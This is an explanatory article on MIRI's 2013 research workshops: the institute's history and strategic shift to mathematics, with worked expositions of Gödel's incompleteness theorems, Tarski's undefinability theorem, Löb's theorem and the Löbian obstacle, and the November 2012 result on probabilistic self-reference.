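# MIRI's 2013 research workshops and the turn to mathematical agent theory

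## The institute before 2013 and the logic its workshops used

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2013 it ran five research workshops, all but one a week long, at which small groups of mathematicians and computer scientists worked on the theory of artificial agents that reason about themselves. They studied whether such an agent could hold sensible probabilities about its own beliefs, whether it could build a successor and have good grounds for trusting it, and whether two programs that read each other's code could prove that they would cooperate. The workshops produced the institute's first sizeable body of technical papers and shaped its research for years.

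Nearly all of those papers rest on a few theorems about formal proof that logicians proved between 1930 and 1955. Until it took up these theorems, the institute was known mostly for essays and conferences.

### The institute from 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, after the idea that machines able to improve themselves might surpass human understanding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that, until 2006, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders meant to build this AI themselves. In 2001 they started work on Flare, a programming language for the purpose, but gave it up two years later.

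The word "Friendly" came from Yudkowsky, and by 2013 the institute used "Friendly AI" for an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. In its first years, the subject consisted largely of his long essays. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discussed how to design a system whose goals would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that such a system should act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought better. Both were works of philosophy and speculative engineering and contained no theorems. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute's account of its own research, the institute consisted only of Yudkowsky until 2004, and none of his early publications described an open problem as precisely as the papers of 2013 did.

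The organisation then grew and changed direction. It hired an executive director in 2004, moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and won the support of the investor Peter Thiel, who matched $100,000 of donations that winter. From 2006 to 2012 it held the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology. Over roughly the same years, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, for the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. MIRI reports that most of its effort was going into outreach by 2006 and continued to until early 2013.

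Between 2003 and 2009, Yudkowsky worked on the design of a Friendly AI that chooses actions by their consequences. He sometimes worked with the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, and in the summer of 2006 also with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay. These sessions produced early versions of many of the problems the institute worked on in 2013. In the summer of 2009, he and Herreshoff returned to a problem the institute later named the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent that acts on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

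The other strand was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky had worked out what he called timeless decision theory by about 2005, but he wrote little of it up before 2009. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on the subject with Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher, Anna Salamon and about a dozen others who came for part of the discussions. The workshop led to a mailing list, and much of the later progress took place there and on LessWrong, mostly through people the institute did not employ. The outreach years thus contributed to the research, because the website that spread the essays also gathered people who could work on the mathematics.

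MIRI published few formal papers in this period. De Blanc wrote one in 2009 on whether expected utility is well defined for an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis, and another in 2011 on "ontological crises", in which an agent replaces the model of the world that its goals refer to. Daniel Dewey wrote in 2011 on how an agent could learn what to value. In a review of twelve years of its public research, MIRI counts these as "three somewhat technical papers" and otherwise lists only a few non-technical works and some philosophical writing on decision theory. It also maintains that, if unpublished work is counted, Yudkowsky alone made far more progress in that period than the workshops did in 2013. That may be true, but outsiders could hardly check it, and a research field cannot build on unpublished work.

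One piece published during the outreach years relates directly to the mathematics of 2013. In August 2008 Yudkowsky posted *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an illustrated proof he had prepared with Herreshoff. It warned in parentheses that the theorem might cause trouble for an AI that modifies itself.

### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for inferring new sentences from old ones. There can be infinitely many axioms, as long as an algorithm can determine whether a given sentence is one of them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The most common rule is modus ponens, which allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B". The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a computer can check a proof without interpreting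 what the sentences mean.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. But inconsistency is the worse failure, because in classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, for addition and multiplication, and for the successor of a number, written x′. So 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Some of its axioms lay down that zero is no number's successor and that different numbers have different successors. Others define the operations step by step, for instance

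x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′.

These already yield 1 + 1 = 2, because 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′. Finally, induction adds one axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and φ holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of all numbers. Logicians write PA ⊢ A for "PA proves A". Almost nobody doubts that PA is consistent, and it can express and prove a great deal about what computer programs do.

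### Sentences about sentences

PA has no words for "sentence" or "proof", but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that numbers can stand in for both. Each symbol gets a number, and these are combined to give each formula, and each list of formulas, a single number of its own. Any coding scheme works if a machine can convert text to numbers and back. The code number of a sentence A is usually written ⌜A⌝.

Operations on text now turn into operations on numbers. Negating a sentence, for example, corresponds to an arithmetical function that takes ⌜A⌝ to ⌜¬A⌝. Checking a proof is mechanical as well, so there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in PA of the sentence with code y. From it one defines the *provability predicate*:

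□A means: there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜A⌝).

□A means "PA proves A", expressed inside PA as a claim about numbers. Although the notation shows the sentence A, the formula it stands for contains only A's code number.

If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, because one can write down the code of the proof and verify it by calculation. But PA does not necessarily prove ¬□A when it fails to prove A, because ¬□A means that an endless search through all possible proofs would never find a proof of A, and no finite calculation can establish that.

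The remaining ingredient is self-reference, which comes from a result called the diagonal lemma. Take any formula F(x) with one free variable. The lemma yields a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

To construct D, let s be the function that takes the code n of a formula B(x) to the code of B(n), the formula applied to its own code. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula F(s(x)), let b be the code of B, and let D be B(b). Written out, D is F(s(b)). Since s(b) is the code of B(b), which is D, D holds if and only if F holds of D's code.

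The lemma guarantees only that D and F(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value. It does not guarantee that they have the same meaning, and the theorems below do not require that. D is often described as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property F, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against taking the phrase literally.

### What a theory cannot prove or define

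Applying the lemma to "not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by the verification just described, and ¬□G, by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is then true. This is the main part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

The second theorem comes from noticing how elementary that argument was. PA can carry it out. Let ⊥ stand for some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Formalising the argument gives

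PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G,

and therefore PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could go on to prove G, which it cannot do unless it is inconsistent. The same reasoning applies far beyond PA. **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem** states that no consistent theory with an algorithm for recognising its axioms and with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

This loss is smaller than it first appears, as the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody. The serious loss is that mathematicians cannot justify strong theories by means of weak, uncontroversial ones, as they had hoped. If a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove that consistency either. A stronger theory can still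 prove a weaker one consistent. For example, adding PA's consistency to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger theory that proves PA consistent. But that theory cannot prove its own consistency, so proving that takes a further axiom, and so on without end.

Truth behaves worse than provability. Suppose that the language of PA contained a formula True(x) for which PA proved, for every sentence A,

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

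A truth predicate should at least make True(⌜φ⌝) equivalent to φ for every sentence φ. Suppose PA had a predicate for which it proved all these equivalences. The diagonal lemma, applied to the predicate's negation, gives a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). L is an arithmetical version of the ancient liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Since True(⌜L⌝) is equivalent to L, PA would prove that L is equivalent to ¬L, and so would be inconsistent. The same argument shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language, a result called **Tarski's undefinability theorem** after the logician Alfred Tarski. Truth for a language has to be defined in a richer language, and defining truth for that language raises the same problem.

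Gödel had run into the undefinability of truth in 1930, before he reached his incompleteness theorems, and it gives a quick way to see why incompleteness had to occur. PA can define provability in PA but not truth, so the two differ. If everything PA proves is true, then some truths have no proof in PA.

### Löb's theorem

Someone who uses PA presumably believes that whatever PA proves is true. By Tarski's theorem PA has no single sentence for that belief, because it has no word for "true". It does have the next best thing, which is a separate sentence for each A:

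□A → A.

Logicians call the scheme "If PA proves A, then A" a reflection principle. PA cannot prove every instance of it, because the instance with ⊥ in place of A is equivalent to PA's consistency. This leaves open whether PA proves enough of the other instances to be useful.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability, the opposite of Gödel's sentence, is provable. Such a sentence H satisfies PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result, which he credited to his paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

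**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

This settles Henkin's question at once, since H satisfies the condition and is therefore provable. The proof uses three facts about the provability predicate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as Löb's conditions:

- (a) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Proofs combine by modus ponens, and PA proves that they do.
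- (c) PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of PA.

Facts (a) and (b) are easy to check, but checking (c) takes about a dozen tedious pages. Given all three and the assumption that PA ⊢ □C → C, the argument runs as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S with PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → C).
2. In particular PA ⊢ S → (□S → C). Applying (a) once and (b) twice gives PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □C).
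3. By (c), PA ⊢ □S → □□S. Together with line 2 this gives PA ⊢ □S → □C.
4. By assumption PA ⊢ □C → C. So PA ⊢ □S → C.
5. Line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1. So PA ⊢ S.
6. By (a), PA ⊢ □S.
7. From lines 4 and 6, PA ⊢ C.

The trick comes from an old joke about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is just what the sentence states. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. This argument is a paradox, and Tarski's theorem prevents it from being carried out in arithmetic. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns it into a valid proof, provided the step from □C to C can be justified. The theorem's assumption justifies that step in line 4.

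*(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky 2020), a later copy of the 2008 slides, illustrates what the theorem forbids with the sentence 1 + 2 = 5. Anyone who trusts PA accepts the statement "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", because they expect PA never to prove that 1 + 2 = 5. But if PA proved the whole statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. So PA, if consistent, cannot prove even this limited claim about its own reliability. It does prove the corresponding statement for 2 + 2 = 4, but only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. The same reasoning applies to open questions. The seven steps would convert a proof in PA that PA is reliable about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) into a proof of the conjecture.

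*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes a puzzle based on an easy misreading of the theorem. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. The mistake is to treat this as the implication (□C → C) → C for every C. By ordinary logic, that implies ¬□C → C, so every unprovable sentence would be true. Since PA does not prove that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

The flaw is in line 6, because fact (a) covers only sentences that PA proves from its own axioms. If one merely *supposes* □C → C, line 5 derives S from PA together with that supposition, which does not show that PA alone proves S. The correct formal version keeps its boxes: □(□C → C) → □C. PA must *prove* that it is reliable about C, not merely be reliable, for □C to follow.

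### Programs that read their own code

The theorems also apply to programs. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, explains that programs can write down the sentences of a formal theory and check its proofs, and that a theory like PA can prove elementary facts about what programs do. A program can therefore search for proofs about programs, including itself. Fenner describes one that reads the text of any program P, searches for a proof that P never halts when given its own text, and halts if it finds one. If this program halted when given its own text, the theory would prove both that it halts and that it does not. So if the theory is consistent, the program runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does, which is Gödel's first theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that anyone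 can already give a theorem prover its own source code and ask for proofs about it. Real machines have limited time and memory, whereas □ ranges over proofs of any length, but these limits do not easily remove the difficulty, because Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The difficulty becomes practical when a program acts on what it proves and must decide whether to leave future decisions to a copy of itself. The natural justification for doing so is that whatever the copy proves will be true. If the copy uses the same theory, this is the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem the program can prove it only for sentences that it can already prove.

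## Why the institute turned to mathematics and how it ran the workshops

In 2012 the Singularity Institute did research, ran a yearly conference and taught people to reason better. By April 2013 it had been renamed MIRI and did almost nothing except research, with mathematics as its priority. The change took about five months and began with a small experiment.

### From the Summit to a new name

In November 2012, four people met in Berkeley for a week to work on a single problem in the theory of Friendly AI. They were Yudkowsky, his earlier collaborator Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász of Google. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute mostly wanted to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and saw only a small chance of a significant result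 in one week. The four did reach a significant result, which they estimated would fill one to three papers.

In December, Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley, bought the Singularity Summit. The institute agreed to help produce the conference for some years and put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Its rationality training had by then moved to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation with its own fundraising that could now take on that work. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, a letter to supporters in July 2013, Muehlhauser (2013) still counted the spread of rationality among the indirect ways to make AI safer, since it would influence the setting in which people built powerful systems.

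Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote in the newsletter's opening letter that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that twelve years of movement-building had gathered enough supporters for the institute to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them.

The sale also obliged the institute to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an institute's work can change. So it chose a name as bland as those of the Santa Fe Institute or the Institute for Advanced Study, to suit the people it now hoped to attract.

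From January to March the staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. On 13 April MIRI (2013) published the resulting plan, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. The institute would put less effort into public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its main research. By then the next workshop had been running for ten days. Muehlhauser's April letter, *Greetings from The Executive Director*, describes a party in San Francisco on 11 April where about fifty people celebrated the "relaunch" and the visiting mathematician Qiaochu Yuan explained the Löbian obstacle.

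### The case for mathematics

MIRI, a small nonprofit, doubted that more outreach would do much good, and two university institutes with more prestige had taken up the same work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was telling the public more about the risks of AI, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do the same.

That left research, but much of what the institute had published was not mathematical. Many of its papers explained ideas that insiders already had. MIRI considered these papers highly useful, because thousands of people read them on its website and the staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts every month. But more papers of the same kind seemed likely to add little, because Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were about to publish a long survey of proposals for handling AI risk, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was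 finishing a book on machine superintelligence.

Other papers dealt with strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could do now to reduce the danger. MIRI thought good strategic work was very valuable but hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it. Newcomers could not easily catch up, because insiders had never clearly written down most of their analysis. The staff researcher Carl Shulman would still spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months on it, but strategy would get only a minority of the research budget.

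MIRI distinguished "philosophy problems" from "math problems" in the theory of Friendly AI. A philosophy problem is so confusing that nobody yet knows how to state it crisply. MIRI's example was how to extrapolate human values, the subject of Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. A math problem, such as the Löbian obstacle, is stated precisely enough for a mathematician to start work on it.

MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would in time turn into math problems, as Claude Shannon had made happen for information in 1948 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice. The precedent closest to the workshops began with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the loose idea that people who reason alike should cooperate because they will all reach the same decision. Moshe Tennenholtz developed it into "program equilibrium", a precise theory of games between programs that read each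 other's code. These precedents are all successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often a vague question stays vague. MIRI also did not argue that the problems already in mathematical form were the most important. It put them first for 2013 because philosophical work, like strategy work, was hard to buy and slow to interest academics.

The comparison with academic interest in mathematics rested largely on one incident. On 22 March, MIRI posted a draft of the result from November. Within hours, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. MIRI reasoned that a mathematician with the right background can quickly grasp a clearly defined problem and enjoy it without caring whether it matters to society. A paper on AI strategy has no such audience, because it crosses disciplines, requires speculation, and depends on assumptions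 that many readers reject, such as the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

A comment from Gowers was good evidence that mathematicians would look at the work but weaker evidence that they would take it up, and by the end of the year Muehlhauser was less confident that they would. In his review of 2013, he wrote that the workshops had exposed many researchers to MIRI's problems but had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He had also noticed that people who approached a problem purely as mathematics could spend all day on questions very close to the institute's interests and produce nothing useful to it. If he was right, being able to treat the problems purely as mathematics made them easier to spread but made the resulting work less likely to help.

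MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage. It believed that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and that the institute was becoming a hub for such research. MIRI was assessing its own researcher, though it had few rivals in 2013 for work described as Friendly AI. The advantage was also narrow, since Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees at the end of the year. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that administrators were easier to find than researchers and could free Yudkowsky from other duties.

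MIRI needed more researchers but put off hiring them. It was somewhat short of money, and it first wanted to test cheaply and quickly which people, problems and working methods produced results. In a workshop it could try out a dozen researchers for a week, whereas a bad hire would be expensive and it would learn about only one person. For 2013, MIRI therefore planned to run several workshops, have Yudkowsky write up open problems so that outsiders could see what there was to work on, and take visiting fellows.

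None of this explains why anyone should want Friendly AI research in the first place. Muehlhauser sketched an answer in June, in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested a more formal version of it, which he did not necessarily endorse:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
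3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most dubious and the least explored. He named alternatives that might do more good, including research on strategy and better technological forecasting. The reasons in the April post do little to support the fourth step. Comparative advantage and academic interest are reasons to think that MIRI could do mathematics well and get noticed for it, but not that the mathematics would make AI safer. Critics pressed the institute on this point over the following year.

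### Where Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky differed

The two men who led the change had different reasons for it. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked both of them what the institute was doing and why. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript.

Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of making AI friendly, that he did not expect this to change, and that MIRI should therefore "just go do it". He had never had much hope that a careless AI project thirty years later could make its system safe by using published results. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the start, though they would not need to work at MIRI. He therefore wanted to gather a community of people who do research, and had little interest in whether they would influence anybody else.

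Muehlhauser agreed that someone had to start on the technical work because nobody else would. But this was only one of his reasons, and he said he gave weight to a wider range of possible futures than Yudkowsky did. He also thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by people who tried to build a Friendly AI, not by philosophers reasoning in the abstract. One such question was how many of the designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse for humanity than an AI that was indifferent to it.

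Muehlhauser also expected technical problems to attract smarter people than strategy did, and he expected some of them to turn to strategy later on their own. His favourite example was Christiano, who had come to the field through an interest in cryptographic methods for confining an AI. According to Muehlhauser, Christiano had become one of the most useful strategists after more than two hundred hours of conversation with Shulman. Muehlhauser was already recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.

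The two had already compromised over this difference in early 2013, when they agreed on a mission statement while revising the institute's bylaws, according to a footnote in MIRI's June post. The statement lists research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Yudkowsky usually spoke as if MIRI or something like it would create the Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped that this would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit was likely to build AI first.

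The disagreement changes what would count as success. If Yudkowsky was right, the theorems had to become parts of a working design, or at least lead to one. On Muehlhauser's view, the workshops could succeed even if nobody ever used the theorems, as long as they brought in able people and taught the institute something about how hard the problem was. But when the decision theorist Wei Dai asked in 2013 what strategic information the technical work had produced, Muehlhauser answered that there was very little so far, since the institute had not been doing it for long.

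### How the workshops ran

The institute gave all six meetings the same title, "Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection", and numbered them starting with the November 2012 trial. The dates and topics below come from the institute's calendar, *Research Workshops*, though the December newsletter lists the trial as ending a day earlier.

| Dates | Place | Length | Participants | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
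| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 1 week | 4 | The Löbian obstacle |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | The Löbian obstacle; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilities for mathematical statements |
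| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | The Löbian obstacle; logic combined with probability |

The April workshop was the broadest. MIRI gathered as many people as it could to work on as many problems as it could, so that it could learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers might contribute later. The twelve participants included Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Christiano and Andrew Critch from Berkeley, Patrick LaVictoire from Wisconsin, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, and Benja Fallenstein from Bristol, who studied mathematics and had recently become a MIRI research associate. Because of other commitments, only five people stayed for all three weeks, and in a later announcement MIRI describes the participants as "coming in and out".

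MIRI did not repeat the three-week format in 2013, and the later workshops covered a narrower set of topics. Each began with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, and some visitors came only for the first day. One of them, the mathematician Nik Weaver, gave a tutorial in December on a paper he had written in response to MIRI's work on self-trust. After the tutorials, the participants worked on the problems together, mostly at whiteboards. During the July workshop, they ordered dinner in after a researcher wondered what they would talk about in a restaurant without whiteboards.

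Anyone with a strong background in mathematics could apply. In July, MIRI (2013) was already announcing the December workshop. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November meeting in Oxford, the first outside Berkeley. Attendance changed from meeting to meeting, and of everyone on the calendar's lists, only Yudkowsky attended all six.

In April, MIRI projected that each further workshop would have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000. The July workshop was within that size range, but the last three of the year each had eleven or more participants, so the projection is a poor guide to their cost. Even at several times that price, a workshop would have been a cheap way to see a dozen researchers at work.

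The workshops were less informative as tests of method. Between the trial and the April workshop, the institute changed the length, the number of people and the number of problems together, so it could not tell which change had made a difference. Muehlhauser judged that July produced less progress per day than April, but he had only his own impression to go on, and the topics had changed as well. At the turn of the year he conceded that MIRI had not yet put much of its plan for cheap, rapid testing into practice. The workshops were more useful for MIRI's original aim for April, which was to find out who was good at the research and which problems people could make progress on.

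### Getting the results into print

The institute produced results faster than it published them. The four participants in the trial had their main result in November 2012, but the first public draft came four months later. In April 2013 several other finished articles were held up because too few volunteers had offered to proofread them, and Muehlhauser called proofreading the biggest bottleneck in publication. Yudkowsky brought a draft on the Löbian obstacle to the April workshop, rewrote much of it after what happened there, and published it in June. That paper took about two months of researchers' time, which an institute with one full-time researcher could hardly spare.

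MIRI therefore tried to divide the labour. Yudkowsky wrote freely in a Facebook group about an open problem, and the writer Robby Bensinger worked with several others to turn his thoughts into readable posts for LessWrong, the first of which appeared in December. Clear writing mattered because the able researchers whom Muehlhauser approached often complained that the institute's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they wanted to make.

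Much of the rest stayed unwritten for longer. The calendar describes an improved result from April, the main proof from July and the decision theory results from September as "still being written up", and those remarks were still on the page when it listed a workshop from July 2018. Some of this work circulated informally in the meantime. *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a short LessWrong post, pointed readers to one participant's take-away thoughts, and Abram Demski, who took part in July, described that workshop's main result on a blog.

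Caution about publishing, as well as slow writing, caused delays. When a LessWrong reader asked how the July workshop had gone, Yuan replied that it had gone well but that Yudkowsky wanted the participants to be more cautious about making their work public. According to a further reply, this applied to only one result, which nobody named. The institute wanted to debate whether to release it, as it had with the result from November.

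Some readers found this worrying because they thought MIRI was badly overrating its own work if it feared that such a theorem might help someone build a dangerous AI. Yuan admitted that he had at first shared a version of the concern. But he argued that publication cannot be undone, so a pause for discussion does very little harm when there is real uncertainty. Muehlhauser, who had not yet seen the result, added that nobody in earlier discussions of this kind had thought they held some fixed percentage of the solution to AI. He also said the institute's recent work had not changed his forecast of when such AI would arrive.

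Yuan's argument is sound for a short delay. It is weaker for MIRI, which had just chosen mathematics partly because academics would notice it, since academics can't notice work they can't read. One reader defended MIRI by noting that academics routinely keep quiet about unpublished results. Another replied that they usually do so because they hope to improve a result or have something better to publish first, which is a different motive from fear of what a theorem might lead to.

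In December the institute tried to release workshop results sooner. Benja Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explains that participants set aside time during the workshop and in the days just after it to write up their results in "quick and somewhat dirty form", while they were still excited about them. They produced seven short reports, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) listed on 31 December, eleven days after the workshop ended. Several built on work from July and November, so writing them also cleared part of the backlog.

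The speed led to problems in the reports, which readers pointed out in the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. One objected that an example in Jeremy Hahn's report on learning from mathematical evidence updated its probabilities incorrectly. Hahn said he could believe it, given how rushed he had been, and offered a modified example to make the same point. Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky's report relied on an unstated assumption, which was conceded in the reply.

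## November 2012: a logic that assigns probabilities to its own truth

Christiano came to the November trial with an idea for getting around Tarski's theorem. Even if a language cannot define its own truth, perhaps it could contain a function that gives each of its sentences a probability, including the sentences that mention the function. Christiano expected to prove that such a function exists by using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution without finding it. The group first tried to show that the idea could not work. The work that survived these attempts became "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", a paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász.

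Abram Demski, who later attended the July 2013 workshop, had already made a suggestion of this kind on a mailing list in August 2009. In *self-referential probability theory*, he argued that the liar paradox does not carry over directly to probabilities, because one cannot infer from a sentence X that X has probability 1. He hoped that a system with such probabilities could learn about itself over time, but he had only the beginning of a formal system and no proof that it was consistent.

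MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* reproduces part of the introduction, which explains why the four authors were dissatisfied with the usual responses to Tarski's theorem. The most popular response is to discuss the truth of one language in a richer one, but this does not help a reasoner that has to assess its own reasoning in the language it has. Another is to accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. The authors objected that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. This approach removes the paradoxes, but also many properties that are useful to anyone interested in self-reference. Assigning probabilities between 0 and 1 seemed a smaller sacrifice, since most meaningful claims have to be treated as uncertain anyway.

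### Coherent probabilities

The construction starts from a language L that can express arithmetic and name the rational numbers, and from a consistent theory T in that language, such as PA or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). Adding a new symbol P to L gives a larger language, L′. The goal is to find a function, also written P, that assigns a number to every sentence of L′.

The letter P has two uses. P(φ) is the number that the function assigns to φ. P(⌜φ⌝), with the code of φ in corner quotes, is an expression in the language, and at first nothing guarantees that it refers to that number.

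A *model* of a language is a mathematical structure in which each of its sentences is either true or false. The function P is *coherent* if there is a probability measure μ over models such that, for every sentence φ,

P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

One can picture drawing a model at random, with P(φ) as the chance that φ is true in the model drawn. Coherence amounts to three rules:

- Every tautology has probability 1.
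- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

Any function that comes from a measure obeys these rules. To prove the converse, one builds a theory at random by going through all the sentences in order and skipping any that the sentences accepted so far already settle. For each of the others, one accepts either the sentence or its negation at random, using the probabilities P gives them conditional on what has been accepted. In the limit, this yields a consistent theory that settles every sentence.

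The chance that this theory contains φ is P(φ). By the third rule, each random choice leaves the expected probability of φ unchanged, and once the choices have settled φ, its probability is 0 or 1. So the chance that it ends at 1 equals its starting value. Since every consistent theory has a model, a measure over these complete theories also gives a measure over models.

P must also assign probability 1 to every axiom of T, so it assigns 1 to every theorem of T, however long the proof. If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture has probability 1 under P even though nobody has found the proof. No real reasoner can recognize every theorem this way, and the workshops of July and December 2013 took up the problem of reasoners with this limitation.

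### The reflection principle and the liar

A coherent function can still be badly wrong about itself. Nothing so far rules out P(φ) = 1 together with probability 0 for the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1". The obvious remedy is a reflection principle that ties the symbol to the function. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent function satisfies this. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which T proves

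G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

G is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, equivalent to the claim that its own probability is less than 1. If P(G) < 1, then P(G) lies between −1 and 1, so the principle gives probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" also has probability 1 by the equivalence, and the principle read from right to left gives P(G) < 1, another contradiction. So no value of P(G) is consistent with the principle.

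The authors therefore kept only the direction from left to right:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.**

A coherent function cannot satisfy this trivially by assigning probability 1 to every claim about its own values, because "P(⌜φ⌝) < a" and "P(⌜φ⌝) > a" contradict each other and cannot both have probability 1.

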